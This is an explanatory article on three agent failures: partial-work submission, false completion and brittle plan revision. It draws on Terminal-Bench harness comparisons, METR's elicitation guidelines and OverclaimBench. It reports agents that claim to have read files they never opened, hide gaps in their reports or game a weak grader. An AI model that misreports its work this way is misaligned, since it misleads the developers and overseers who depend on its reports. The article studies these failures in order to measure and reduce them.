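# How AI agents submit partial work, wrongly confirm completion and fail to revise their plans

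## How an agent decides to stop, and three ways it goes wrong

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly acts through tools such as a command line or a web browser, reads the results, and chooses its next step. Agents write software, clean data and carry out research tasks, often for hours with nobody watching. But the underlying models mostly learned to answer a person who reads each reply and can respond to it. When such a model works alone, three failures recur. The agent may submit only part of the task, say the task is finished when it is not, or keep to a plan that new information has undermined. KRAFTON AI, the AI arm of a South Korean game company, named the three failures together in 2026 after studying agents on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks.

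### The loop and its endings

The software around the model is called the harness, or sometimes the scaffold. It supplies the model's instructions and tools, runs the actions the model requests, and determines when the run ends. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a tool request or a message for the user. If it requests a tool, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This can repeat for hundreds of tool calls, until the model returns a message without a tool request.

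Anthropic's developer documentation gives the example of a request to fix the failing tests in one file. The model runs the tests, and three fail. It reads the source file and the test file, edits the source, and runs the tests again, and all three pass. Its next reply contains only text: "Fixed the auth bug, all three tests pass now." The run ends because that reply has no tool call.

Each pass makes the prompt longer, and a model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When the prompt nears that limit, the harness replaces older parts of the run with a summary, which developers call compaction. Anthropic warns that the summary may leave out specific instructions from early in the run, which is a problem if one of them was to do every item on a long list.

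Some harnesses also give the model a tool for declaring the task done. GitHub's *The agent loop*, the documentation for its Copilot command-line agent, describes separate signals for "the loop has ended" and "the task is complete". The harness always emits the first, but it emits the second only if the model has called the tool. In ordinary chat, the model can skip the tool without consequence. In unattended mode, a model that stops without calling it gets an automatic message telling it to keep working.

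Finally, a run can hit a limit that developers have set on the number of turns or the money spent. In Anthropic's example, a cap of two turns would have stopped the run before the edit. The harness labels such endings as errors. It labels a normal ending "success", which Anthropic defines as the model having "finished the task normally". This label describes how the loop ended, so it would have been the same if the model had sent the same closing sentence with two tests still failing.

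The basic loop does not compare the work with the request. A developer who wants that comparison has to add a completion check, a step the run must pass before it can end. Even a dedicated "done" signal may not show that the work is done. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined published runs on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday chores in simulated email, payment and shopping apps. Agents on AppWorld finish by writing "success" or "fail" to a database, and two of the four agent designs wrote "success" every time they finished, whatever they had achieved.

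### What training rewards

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then train it further to be a useful assistant. In the usual method for this further training, people rank alternative responses, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and reinforcement learning trains the assistant to produce responses that the second model scores highly. *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) cites OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) as an early success of this method.

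*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng et al., 2025) formulates this as a single-step decision problem. The model receives a prompt, gives a response *a* and gets a score *r(a)*, and the episode ends. Training maximises the expected value of *r(a)*, which excludes anything that happens afterwards. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley et al., 2025) argues that a model can score well on each reply and still produce a poor result for the user. Its example is a model that drafts a decent introduction and conclusion for an incoherent article.

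Training for agent work scores the whole run instead. In Zhang and colleagues' notation, it maximises the expected value of Σ γ^t R(s_t, a_t). This sum adds up the rewards *R* for each action *a* in each situation *s* over the steps *t* of a run, with a factor γ below one that discounts later rewards. Rewards may come for finishing the task, for progress along the way, or both. Some set-ups give only a single reward at the end of the run. *Learning Agentic Policy from Action Guidance* (2026) gives a run 1 if it solves the task and 0 if it does not. According to *Learning to Act under Noise* (2026), a widely adopted scheme has a verifier examine the final state, or the full record of the run, and return a single number.

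Agents built on current models usually show the effects of both kinds of training, so it is hard to attribute a given failure to either. The conversational setting does explain why ending a turn too soon used to do little harm. In Bolin's illustration, Codex adds a diagram to a document and reports that it has done so. The user answers that the diagram "is missing the bike shed", and the loop starts again with the complaint appended. The user supplies the check that the loop lacks. In an unattended run, the harness treats the same closing message as the end of the job. An offer to continue or a request for confirmation, which would be polite in a chat, then ends the work because nobody is there to answer.

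### Three failures in one task

Suppose a developer asks an agent to convert forty test files from an old testing framework to a new one, gives it ample time and money, and goes home.

The agent converts thirty-one files and then sends a message with no tool call, saying that the other nine follow the same pattern. This is partial-work submission, which means ending a run with required parts of the task not done, although the agent could have continued.

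Now suppose the harness responds by asking whether the task is complete, and the agent answers yes. This is false completion, which means stating or confirming that a task is finished when it is unfinished or wrong. An agent also makes this error if it converts all forty files but turns nine of them into tests that can never fail, then reports that the job is done.

Brittle plan revision is failing to change a plan well when new information calls for it. Earlier in the run, at file twelve, the agent reads a notice that the next release will remove a shared helper, a piece of code that all its converted files rely on. A competent programmer would stop, find a replacement and go back over the first eleven files, but the agent carries on as before. Overreacting also counts as brittle plan revision, for instance if the agent throws away eleven usable files and starts again.

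A developer may also find only thirty-one converted files in the morning for other reasons. The agent may have been unable to convert the thirty-second, perhaps because the new framework lacks a feature the file needs, in which case more effort would not have helped. Or it may have run out of time. These causes are easy to confuse in benchmark results. *Benchmarks as Software*, an audit of Terminal-Bench, found that moving the same OpenAI model from the Codex harness to another, Terminus 2, lowered accuracy by up to 29.9 percentage points. Raising the time budget for each task closed the gap. Someone who saw only the original scores could have concluded that the agent was unable to do the tasks or had given up, when it needed more time.

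If the agent correctly states in its final report, the closing message describing what it did, that it converted thirty-one of the forty files, there is no false completion. There may still be partial-work submission, because nine files remain unconverted.

Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in the grader, the test a benchmark or trainer uses to measure success. If the grader merely counted files that mention the new framework, an agent could add one line to each of the remaining nine and get full marks. False completion doesn't require such a flaw, and a false claim may earn the agent nothing. The two overlap when a grader relies on what the agent reports. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) suggests, without testing it, that training may reward the appearance of completion in this way.

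### Work done and work claimed

Whether the work is finished and whether the agent claims that it is finished are separate facts, which gives four combinations.

| | The agent claims to have finished | The agent does not claim to have finished |
|---|---|---|
| **Work finished** | Forty files converted, forty reported | Forty files converted, but the agent goes on editing until a limit cuts it off |
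| **Work unfinished or wrong** | Thirty-one files converted, forty reported | Thirty-one files converted and thirty-one reported, or a limit ends the run before any report |

A grader that looks only at the files gives both cells of the top row a 1 and both cells of the bottom row a 0. But the difference between the two bottom cells matters to the developer. An agent that accurately reports finishing thirty-one files leaves a morning's work on the other nine, but if it falsely reports finishing all forty, its work may go into the product with nine old tests that can still break. If two agents each fail twenty jobs in a hundred, both score 80%, even if one flags all twenty failures and the other flags none.

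Agents differ widely in how often they claim to have done something they haven't. Advani took 1,730 failed runs from tau2-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company, and sorted them by the wording of the agent's last message. In 36% of the runs, the agent claimed an action that had not happened, such as a refund. In 44%, it acknowledged that it could not finish or handed over to a human. The rest were ambiguous. The share of failures with a false claim ranged from 13% to 79% across models. Sorting by wording is crude, but it agreed with human readers on 91.5% of a sample of 200.

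On AppWorld, the share of false claims was higher, at 75.8%. That figure covers older models and includes only runs in which the agent declared an outcome, so it doesn't describe failures in general. The company Turing analyzed recent agents on the harder tasks of Terminal-Bench 3 and classed 65.4% of failures as confident false completion.

Models also differ within the top row of the table. In *Done, But Not Sure*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models as household robots in simulated homes. The agent saw only camera images, got no confirmation that an action had worked, and had to end each episode with a report. Chen and colleagues scored episodes first on the state of the house alone, then with a correct report also required. Two models, Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B, left the house in the right state almost equally often, in 40.4% and 39.9% of 1,000 episodes. When a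 correct report was also required, Doubao's score fell to 37.1% and InternVL's to 17.4%. InternVL often reached the goal but kept moving until it ran out of steps. The gap may be a different size in software work, because a coding agent can rerun a test, while these agents had to judge from a picture.

The table has no separate cell for brittle plan revision, because this failure concerns how the agent carries out the task rather than how it finishes. The agent that ignored the notice about the helper might convert all forty files and report all forty as converted, and its work might pass every test until the next release.

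### Early surrender as a fixable fault

Evaluators had noticed some of these problems before agents could work for hours. In March 2024 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, published guidelines for elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability in a test. METR was concerned that tests would underestimate what models can do. If a model fails because it gave up, a small improvement by somebody else might reveal a capability that the test missed.

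METR therefore separated "real" failures, which have no obvious fix, from "spurious" ones, which a little training or a better harness should remove on nearly any task. In some spurious failures, the agent acts as if a user were present. It does part of the task and suggests that someone else complete the rest, waits for approval, or assumes that a human is handling some of the steps. In others, it gives up with plenty of its token budget left (tokens are the units of text that a model reads and writes) or submits an answer without checking it. METR told evaluators to fix such failures and rerun the task, or even to count the run as a success.

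METR put two planning problems, dropping an approach too easily and pursuing an unpromising one for too long, in a separate category called "tradeoffs", where a correction that helps on one task may do harm on another. That seems right for the forty files. Telling an agent to keep going might get the last nine converted, but it would do nothing about the helper and could make matters worse. But METR had not tested the scheme, and described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

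It applied them later that year to GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model. Of 152 failed runs, METR judged 78 spurious, 68 real and 6 tradeoffs. In 18 runs the main mistake was an early return, meaning that the agent submitted an answer far short of the token limit and before it had enough information to know that it was done. One agent, which had to recover a word from its scrambled digital fingerprint, wrote a single search script and then submitted a random guess, "fence", on one of the easiest tasks in the set. METR also took ten failed runs in which the agent had jumped to an unsupported conclusion, often just before submitting. It rewound each run to that point and sampled new actions until one followed from the reasoning so far. Four of the ten then succeeded. The sample was small and hand-picked, but the model could evidently do the task in those four runs.

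OpenAI tried to correct this through the prompt. Its *GPT-4.1 Prompting Guide*, from April 2025, recommended three reminders for every agent, one of them to "keep going until the user's query is completely resolved". The other two covered tool use and planning. With all three in place, OpenAI's internal score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, rose by close to 20%, though that figure does not show how much the reminder to keep going contributed. OpenAI's guidance for GPT-6.2 still includes an instruction not to "stop after describing what you could do", and not to give a partial answer while there is any way to proceed.

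## A harness that asked "are you sure?": Terminus 2 and Terminus-KIRA

Developers can tell a model at the start of a task to persist, or have the harness question the model when it declares the task done. Terminus 2, the reference harness for Terminal-Bench, asks once, in effect, "are you sure?". KRAFTON AI concluded that models tend to answer yes even when the work is incomplete or wrong. It worked with the company Ludo Robotics to build a modified harness called Terminus-KIRA, which scored more than ten percentage points higher with three leading models of early 2026. But the developers changed a lot besides the question, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from better checking.

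### Terminal-Bench and its plain harness

Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks for an agent working in a command line, such as configuring a server, compiling software or training a model. According to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), each task includes a written instruction, a container (an isolated computer environment) to work in, a set of automated tests, and a reference solution that shows one valid approach.

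The tests examine the state of the container, so the agent's final report has no effect on its score. The agent doesn't see the tests while it works. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), a comparison of harnesses, points out that agents therefore have to decide for themselves what counts as success, and that they also produce the evidence they use in their final check. In one task from a later edition of the benchmark, the agent must design an 8-bit game console whose simulated video output matches a reference frame pixel by pixel. An agent that checks only whether a picture appears may sincerely report success and still fail the tests.

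Sometimes the tests are at fault. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* describes a revision that repaired 28 of the 89 tasks. Nine relied on outside resources that had changed since the benchmark was built, and eight allowed too little time or computing power for valid solutions to finish consistently. In the other eleven, the instructions did not match the tests. One task called for a PostgreSQL query, but its tests were written for the Spark SQL dialect. An agent that followed the instructions and confirmed completion would have looked like a case of false completion. KRAFTON AI developed its harness before these repairs.

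The benchmark's creators wrote their own harness to compare models fairly. Terminal-Bench's *Terminus* (2025) gives three objections to using products such as Claude Code for this: some often stop to ask the user for approval, some work only with one company's models, and they run inside the task's container, where a broken installation can also disable the agent. Terminus runs outside the container, never asks for user input, and gives the model a single tool, a terminal session that the model controls by sending keystrokes. Its designers kept it "intentionally simple" to avoid favouring any one model.

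The current version of Terminus 2 has a default limit of one million turns, according to Harbor's documentation, *Terminus-2*, so a run usually ends when the model marks the task complete or time runs out. If the context window is nearly full, the harness compacts the history in three steps. One instance of the model writes a summary, another reads only the summary and asks about missing information, and a third answers from the full history. The task description stays in the prompt during this routine compaction, so the model can still compare its work with the original request when it decides to stop.

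*DAR* (Dou, Jurayj and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI agents on legal and policy questions, describes the confirmation step as a single question that the harness asks when the model signals completion. The question adds no evidence about the work, so it is useful only if the model answers differently when the work is wrong.

Let *s* be the probability that the model answers yes to "are you sure?" when its work is sound, and *f* the probability that it answers yes when its work is faulty. A yes multiplies the odds that the work is sound by *s/f*. If the model always says yes, the ratio is 1 and the answer carries no information. If it says yes to all sound work but only half of faulty work, a yes doubles the odds. The question could still help if it leads the model to run another test before answering, but Terminus 2 does not require that.

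### Three claims about why agents fail

Dou and colleagues summarize KRAFTON AI's diagnosis as three claims, all of them about tendencies and none with a rate attached.

The claim about partial work is that models trained to assist people tend to submit part of a task instead of completing it, and that Terminus 2 does little to counter this. Reading failed runs can establish that agents stop early, but not that conversational training causes them to.

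The claim about false completion is that models tend to answer yes to the confirmation question even when the task is incomplete or wrong. It is the easiest of the three claims to measure, since the harness records the question, the answer and the test result. A useful measurement would also include the cases in which the model answered no and went back to work. Some of those runs may then pass, so a high share of yes answers among failed runs is partly inevitable.

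KRAFTON AI's third claim is that models plan well from the information they have at the start but have trouble revising the plan after they learn something new. Testing this would require knowing what a good revision looked like at the time, which a pass or fail at the end doesn't show. An agent may change its plan sensibly but too late to pass, or it may pass with a bad plan that happened to work. Researchers have since designed experiments to test this by controlling when the new information arrives.

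More recent evidence supports the second claim. *Finding the Right Fit* examined all 45 tasks that the Chinese model Kimi K3 failed on Terminal-Bench 4 under a harness called openJiuwen. In 35 of them, the agent ended with a final report, and in all 35 it stated that it had verified every specified requirement. Lost instructions are unlikely to explain this, because the harness had to compress the history in only one of the 63 tasks. In that task, it reduced 1,450 messages to three and still kept the measured scores, the rejected alternatives and the place to resume.

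Those reports fit false completion better than they fit an assistant knowingly leaving part of the job to someone else. Such an assistant would normally mention what remains, but the 35 agents reported that nothing did. They may have claimed to run checks they had skipped, or run checks that were too weak, and the reports alone do not show which. The study also does not show how often successful runs ended with the same sentence.

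### What Terminus-KIRA changed

agskills.dev's *scratch-pad* reproduces the overview that KRAFTON AI and Ludo Robotics published with their code. They began with a copy of Terminus 2, and list eight further milestones in its development. Three of these bear directly on how the agent decides to stop.

They rewrote the standing instructions to cover the agent's autonomy and the constraints of its environment. They added the original task instruction to the completion check, so the model sees the request again when it marks the task complete. They also replaced the plain confirmation question with a checklist. To finish, the model calls the `task_complete` tool, which triggers a second confirmation covering the requirements, the robustness of the solution, and how the work would look to a test engineer, a quality-assurance engineer and a user.

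The different viewpoints are supposed to suggest different checks. If the task is to set up a web server, a test engineer might send it a malformed request, a quality-assurance engineer might go through the instruction line by line, and a user might open the page. A model that has only opened the page may then notice that it skipped the other two checks. But the same model takes all three viewpoints and works from the same history each time, so if it misread the instruction, it may repeat the misreading in all three. The overview does not describe any independent test that the harness runs before it lets the agent stop.

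The other five milestones are mostly engineering:

- **Tool calls.** In Terminus 2, the model writes its commands as JSON or XML text, which the harness has to parse. Terminus-KIRA declares its tools through the model provider's interface and gets structured requests back. The developers say this made the prompt much shorter and the outputs more reliable.
- **Output.** The harness caps terminal output at 30 kilobytes, to stop a long log from filling the context window.
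- **Images.** A new tool, `image_read`, lets the model look at an image file directly.
- **Waiting.** The harness adds a marker after each command. When the marker appears, the harness knows that the command has finished and continues at once, even if the model had asked for a longer wait.
- **Temperature.** The developers set this parameter, which controls the randomness of the model's output, to 1 when the model uses its reasoning mode.

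Some of these could make the model appear to give up less often without changing its attitude to the task. Terminus 2 offers only a text terminal, so a model that needs to read a chart has to analyze the pixels with code or guess. An image tool fixes the problem if the model gives up because it cannot see the picture, but not if it leaves the picture to a human out of habit.

The time saved on waiting could matter even more. If the model allows sixty seconds for a command that takes two, the marker saves 58 seconds, and this may happen dozens of times in a run. Official submissions can't extend the time limits, so the saved seconds give the agent more time to work. *Benchmarks as Software*, the audit of Terminal-Bench, found that extra time was enough to close the gap between two harnesses.

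The list has no separate milestone for brittle plan revision. However, the tool for running commands takes an analysis and a plan along with the commands, so the model can regularly reconsider its plan, though it can also restate the old one.

### A gain with many possible causes

The overview reports scores of about 75% with three models. Snorkel AI gives scores for the same models under Terminus 2 on the same edition of the benchmark. Two other papers add results for weaker models. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) takes results for Claude Haiku 4.5 from the official leaderboard, and *Mixture of Self-Improving Branches For Agent Harness Optimization* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares the two harnesses running Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 58 of the tasks.

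| Model | Terminus 2 | Terminus-KIRA | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 64.7% | 75.5% | 10.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.9% | 75.7% | 12.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63.0% | 74.8% | 11.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (58 tasks) | 34.5% | 43.1% | 8.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28.3% | 33.7% | 5.4 |

Lee and colleagues report 74.7% for Opus 4.6 under Terminus-KIRA, a point below the developers' figure. With the lower figure, the gain would be 11.8 points. The result for Sonnet corresponds to 25 tasks solved instead of 20, a difference that could easily be chance.

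The new harness removed roughly a third of the failures for the three strongest models, but less than a tenth for Haiku. Perhaps more of the strong models' failures have causes that a harness can fix, while weak models more often lack the ability. The pattern fits METR's division between spurious and real failures, but it would also appear if only strong models could use the checklist well or benefit from the image tool.

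Part of the gain may also come from tuning the harness on the benchmark. Lee and colleagues cite Terminus-KIRA among the projects that describe repeatedly adjusting a harness on Terminal-Bench itself. Developers who do this may unintentionally select changes that suit those 89 tasks. Dong and colleagues' comparison doesn't rule this out, because they kept the 58 tasks out of their own search for better harnesses, but Terminus-KIRA's creators had already had access to them.

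Dou and colleagues tested both harnesses in another field, using questions about tax, immigration and airline baggage rules, each with a ten-minute limit. On tax calculations, GPT-5.2 answered 30% correctly with the whole statute in its prompt, 51% under Terminus 2 and 60% under Terminus-KIRA. But it predicted the outcomes of immigration appeals less accurately under Terminus-KIRA than under Terminus 2. Qwen3.5-35B, a small open model, fell from 34% on the tax calculations with the statute in its prompt to 23% under Terminus 2 and 11% under Terminus-KIRA. The much larger Qwen3.5-397B scored 53% with the statute in its prompt, 29% under Terminus 2 and 77% under Terminus-KIRA.

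The open models also ran out of time in 24.9% of their trials under Terminus-KIRA, compared with 3.0% under Terminus 2. Longer checking is one possible reason, though Dou and colleagues did not measure its effect separately. A checklist that catches an error when time is unlimited might prevent the agent from submitting a correct answer within a ten-minute limit.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the checklist. Eight changes that could each be on or off give 256 possible harnesses, and comparing Terminus 2 with Terminus-KIRA covers only two of them. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, likewise says that the leaderboard's entries are "not a randomized ablation", since they may differ in prompts, versions, budgets and implementation.

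Researchers could test the checklist with an ablation, which changes one component and keeps everything else the same. They would run Terminus-KIRA with the old question in place of its checklist, using the same model and time limit. They should also add the checklist alone to Terminus 2, because its effect may differ between the two agents. The checklist might help only when faster waiting leaves the agent enough time to act on it. It would also be easy to compare version 1.0 of Terminus-KIRA, which kept the old text format for commands, with version 1.1, which introduced structured tool calls. The changelog gives no separate score for either version.

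Even a proper ablation might miss a modest effect. Official submissions run each of the 89 tasks five times, for 445 runs. If the runs were independent, a score near 75% would have a standard error of about two points, and the difference between two harnesses' scores would have a standard error of about three. If a checklist raised the score by three points, the gain would be hard to distinguish from chance unless the researchers compared results task by task or ran many more trials.

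*Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) reports a similar ablation of a different harness, which has an exit gate that checks the work before the agent may finish. Removing the gate left a nine-billion-parameter model's score on development tasks within noise. For a four-billion-parameter model, removing it did not lower the score on development tasks, but the score on new tasks fell by 7.7 points and the delivery rate on them fell from 88% to 73%. So a completion check can help at least one small model deliver its work. This ablation does not test whether a checklist like KRAFTON AI's would do the same for a large model.

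The same experiments show why one cannot simply divide a gain among a harness's parts. The larger model's harness also contained a ledger and a file of lessons from earlier runs. With the ledger alone, the model scored about the same as with no harness additions. With both the ledger and the lessons, it gained 7.6 points on the development tasks and 9.2 on new ones, and there is no single answer to how many of those points came from the ledger.

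Some changes in a bundle may even lower the score. Lee and colleagues built a system in which an AI agent repeatedly proposes changes to a harness and reads the results. Two early candidates combined repairs to the harness's structure with edits to the prompt, and both scored worse than before. The agent identified the prompt edits they shared as a possible cause, tested the structural repairs without them, and eventually chose a smaller addition that became the best candidate of the run. Terminus-KIRA could likewise contain a change that lowers its score by a few points, hidden by others that raise it more.

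When Snorkel AI's partners in the benchmark repaired the faulty tasks, Claude Code's score with Opus 4.6 rose from 58.0% to 70.1%, while Terminus 2's score with the same model rose only from 62.9% to 63.8%. The repairs thus shifted the two harnesses' relative scores by about as much as KRAFTON AI's entire reported gain. Terminus-KIRA was not among the eleven entries on Snorkel AI's list for the repaired edition, which ended in May 2026.

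### Does assistant training explain early stopping?

According to the assistant-training explanation, a model stops early because it learned to take turns with a person. If so, reminding it to keep working should help a lot, even though the reminder gives it no new ability.

The best evidence for this is that GPT-4.1's coding score rose after OpenAI added its three reminders to the prompt. OpenAI said the reminders turned the model from "a chatbot-like state" into a more eager agent. The persistence reminder is meant to stop the model from handing control back to the user too soon.

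In a separate test, prompting the model to plan explicitly raised its pass rate by 4%. If the effects simply added up, the other two reminders together would account for most of the nearly 20% rise, but OpenAI reported no test of persistence alone. It also measured a 2% gain from passing tool descriptions through its interface instead of writing them into the prompt. Terminus-KIRA made a similar engineering change, and OpenAI's result suggests the effect is modest, at least for that model on that benchmark.

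OpenAI's full prompt for the benchmark complicates the explanation. In it, OpenAI tells the model never to end its turn without having solved the problem and calls insufficient testing the "NUMBER ONE failure mode" on these tasks. A model that fixes the obvious bug and misses an edge case has stopped too early, though it may well have treated the whole problem as solved. Telling it that no human will help would not reveal the edge case.

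The success of a reminder also does not show why the model originally stopped early. A model trained to follow instructions will tend to work longer when told to, whether it had stopped out of conversational habit, because its training rewarded short runs, or because it misjudged how much effort the user wanted. KRAFTON AI's results have the same limitation, because its developers held each model fixed and changed only the software around it. That can show that a failure is preventable, but not how the model acquired it. To find out, researchers would need to train one copy of a pretrained model mainly on conversation and another mainly on long unattended tasks, then compare how the two stop under the same harness.

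Newer models provide some evidence against the strong version of this explanation, that a weak completion check is enough to make assistant-trained models fail. Terminus 2 takes third, fourth and fifth place out of eleven on Snorkel AI's list for the repaired benchmark, despite its plain confirmation question. It scored 78.2% with GPT-5.5, against 83.4% for OpenAI's own Codex harness, and 74.6% with Claude Opus 4.8, against 78.9% for Claude Code. With Gemini 3 Pro it scored 74.4%, eight points more than Google's own harness.

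Codex's basic loop has no confirmation question, yet on the repaired benchmark Codex beat Terminus 2 by 22.5 points with GPT-5.4 and by 5.2 with GPT-5.5. Its advantage probably didn't come from a more demanding question at the end. Given what the audit of the benchmark found, time limits are a likelier explanation for the larger gap.

But a high score does not show that a model has lost the habit. GPT-5.5 still failed more than a fifth of its runs under Terminus 2, and the leaderboard does not separate the runs it abandoned from those it wrongly confirmed as complete and those it could not do. Developers have also continued to use persistence prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* recommends one, along with a higher reasoning effort setting, to developers who want fewer clarifying questions and less "handing back to the user". The evidence fits the weaker claim that conversational habits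 cause some early stopping and that prompts can reduce it, but it does not support treating assistant training as the main cause of all three failures.

### When handing work back is right

An agent may be right to return unfinished work if someone is there to respond and it says what is unfinished. The GPT-5 guide leaves this choice to the developer. It offers some prompts that give the agent more autonomy and others that limit how much it investigates before it answers or asks.

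In the mismatched database task, for example, a programmer who was told to write PostgreSQL but noticed signs that the system used Spark SQL would ask which one to use. The answer might take ten seconds and save an hour of work in the wrong dialect. The benchmark doesn't let the agent ask, so an agent trained or prompted to do well on it learns to pick an interpretation and carry on.

Suppose the agent's best guess is wrong with probability *p*, a wrong guess wastes time *L*, and asking takes time *c*. If the person's answer would settle the matter, asking is worthwhile roughly when *pL* is greater than *c*. *c* may be a minute if the person is at the next desk, or a whole night of lost work if they have gone home. In the second case, a sensible agent will proceed on more of its guesses, or at least do the parts that do not depend on the answer.

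For actions that are hard to undo, *L* can be large enough to justify waiting even then. Terminal-Bench's creators attribute the approval requests in other agents to "well-placed security concerns" and warn against using Terminus in sensitive environments, where it could do irreparable damage. They allow it full autonomy because the benchmark runs in a sealed container. The same reasoning limits how far a developer should copy Terminus-KIRA's autonomy instructions into a product that can delete a customer's files.

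An example in OpenAI's guide for GPT-4.1 shows the difference. The model receives a bug report consisting of one misspelled word, "Typerror". It replies that this is too vague to start debugging and lists what it needs to find out, beginning with the exact error message. Then, under instructions to solve the problem autonomously, it lists the project's files to look for clues. If the person who reported the bug were still in the conversation, asking them for the full message would be quicker and more reliable.

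## Unread files and misleading reports: OverclaimBench and real coding sessions

Terminal-Bench does not score what an agent says about its work, so its results cannot show how often a final report is wrong. OverclaimBench, released in September 2026, compares the report with a log of the files the agent opened. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, agents asked to review a set of files left at least one of them unread in 67.9% of runs, and 80.4% of those runs ended with a report that misled the reader about the unread files. Studies of ordinary coding sessions give rates between 0.1% and 37% for similar-sounding problems. Much of that spread comes from differences in what the researchers counted.

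### Five long reviews

Tara Research, which created the benchmark, wrote five tasks in which an agent reviews a folder of files and delivers a one-page brief. The researchers planted up to four serious defects in each folder.

| Task | Files | Planted defects | Example of a defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security audit of a billing service | 100 | 4 | The service stores full card numbers and returns them on request |
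| Review of a cloud infrastructure | 100 | 1 | A fraud alarm's automatic response is switched off |
| Release check on a payments service | 221 | 4 | A batch request checks permission only for the first account |
| Review of mathematical proofs | 240 | 3 | A proof contains an incorrect step |
| Sprint planning from a team's backlog | 519 | 3 | A nightly backup reports success while failing |

An agent can finish these reviews, because the tools work and every folder fits in the context window of every proprietary model in the study. The largest folder, the proofs, takes up 76% of the smallest window, and the others take up 27% or less. The prompts also ask the agent to explain how it scoped its review, so an agent that chose to read only a sample of the files could say so there.

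The researchers ran each proprietary model in its maker's command-line harness: Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5 in Claude Code, three versions of GPT-5.6 (luna, terra and sol) in Codex, Grok-4.6 in Grok Build, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in Antigravity. They also ran four open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, in Claude Code. Each model did each task twenty times, except that Gemini refused the three tasks involving code. That made 1,140 runs.

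OverclaimBench counts a file as opened if the output of any tool call contained at least one of its lines that appears in no other file. A filename in a directory listing doesn't count, but a single such line returned by a search does. This standard is generous. In one run, GPT-5.6-sol saw only 57% of the lines in 240 proofs but reported that it had read all 240. OverclaimBench counts that run as a complete review because the agent saw something from every proof. Agents saw every line in only 19.3% of runs.

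When a run left any file unopened, a judge model, Claude Opus 4.8, compared the final report with the lists of opened and unopened files and gave it one of three labels. "False claim" applies to reports that say the agent read files it never opened. Sonnet 5, for instance, opened one of the 240 proofs and wrote that it had read all of them "in full". "Undisclosed gap" applies to reports that make no such claim but don't mention the unopened files. GPT-5.6-terra correctly wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service, but it had never looked inside 85 of them. "Honest disclosure" applies to reports that acknowledge the unread files. Opus 5 wrote that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line, and called the 113 unread proofs in one folder "the main gap in what I'm telling you".

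OverclaimBench counts a report as misleading if it contains a false claim or an undisclosed gap. The researchers had the judge label every incomplete run eight more times, and all eight labels agreed in 91.1% of cases. Most disagreements were over whether a misleading report contained a false claim or only an undisclosed gap, which doesn't affect the 80.4% figure. Repeating the labels can't reveal a mistake the judge makes every time, but the judge's task was fairly narrow because the list of unopened files came from the log.

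### How often the reports misled

In 774 of the 1,140 runs (67.9%), the agent left at least one file unopened. It falsely claimed a complete review in 409 of these, did not disclose the gap in 213 and disclosed it in 152. Its report was therefore misleading in 622 runs, which is 80.4% of the incomplete runs and 54.6% of all runs.

| Model | Runs with an unread file | Share of those that misled | Share of all runs that misled |
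|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 59.0% | 36% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60% | 65.0% | 39% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 75.5% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60% | 66.7% | 40% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57% | 82.5% | 47% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59% | 94.9% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67% | 85.1% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% | 82.7% | 62% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82% | 75.6% | 62% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82% | 90.2% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78% | 96.2% | 75% |
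| Gemini 3.1 Pro (two tasks) | 100% | 85.0% | 85% |

The last two columns rank the models differently. When GPT-5.6-sol skipped a file, it almost never said so, while Sonnet 5 disclosed about one gap in six. But GPT-5.6-sol finished more of its reviews, so a developer who gave both models the same jobs would have received fewer misleading reports from GPT-5.6-sol.

Counting only outright false claims changes the ranking again. Grok-4.6 made one in 8 of its 100 runs, the lowest rate of any model, but did not mention a gap in another 54. Opus 5 always either disclosed the gap or claimed there was none.

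An agent that leaves required files unread has submitted partial work, and if it then claims a full review, it has also committed false completion. The undisclosed gaps are harder to classify. Terra's sentence about compiling 221 modules is accurate, but a manager deciding whether to release the payments service would probably take it to mean that the agent had read the code.

These rates describe demanding reviews and should not be applied to agent work in general. The researchers made the folders large and scattered the evidence partly because simpler folders did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also refined the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models.

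### What the unread files cost

*Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026), the same team's summary of the project, stresses that skipping files had consequences. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, about 1.8 times the 32.4% missed by agents that had opened every file. Agents with an undisclosed gap missed 42.0%.

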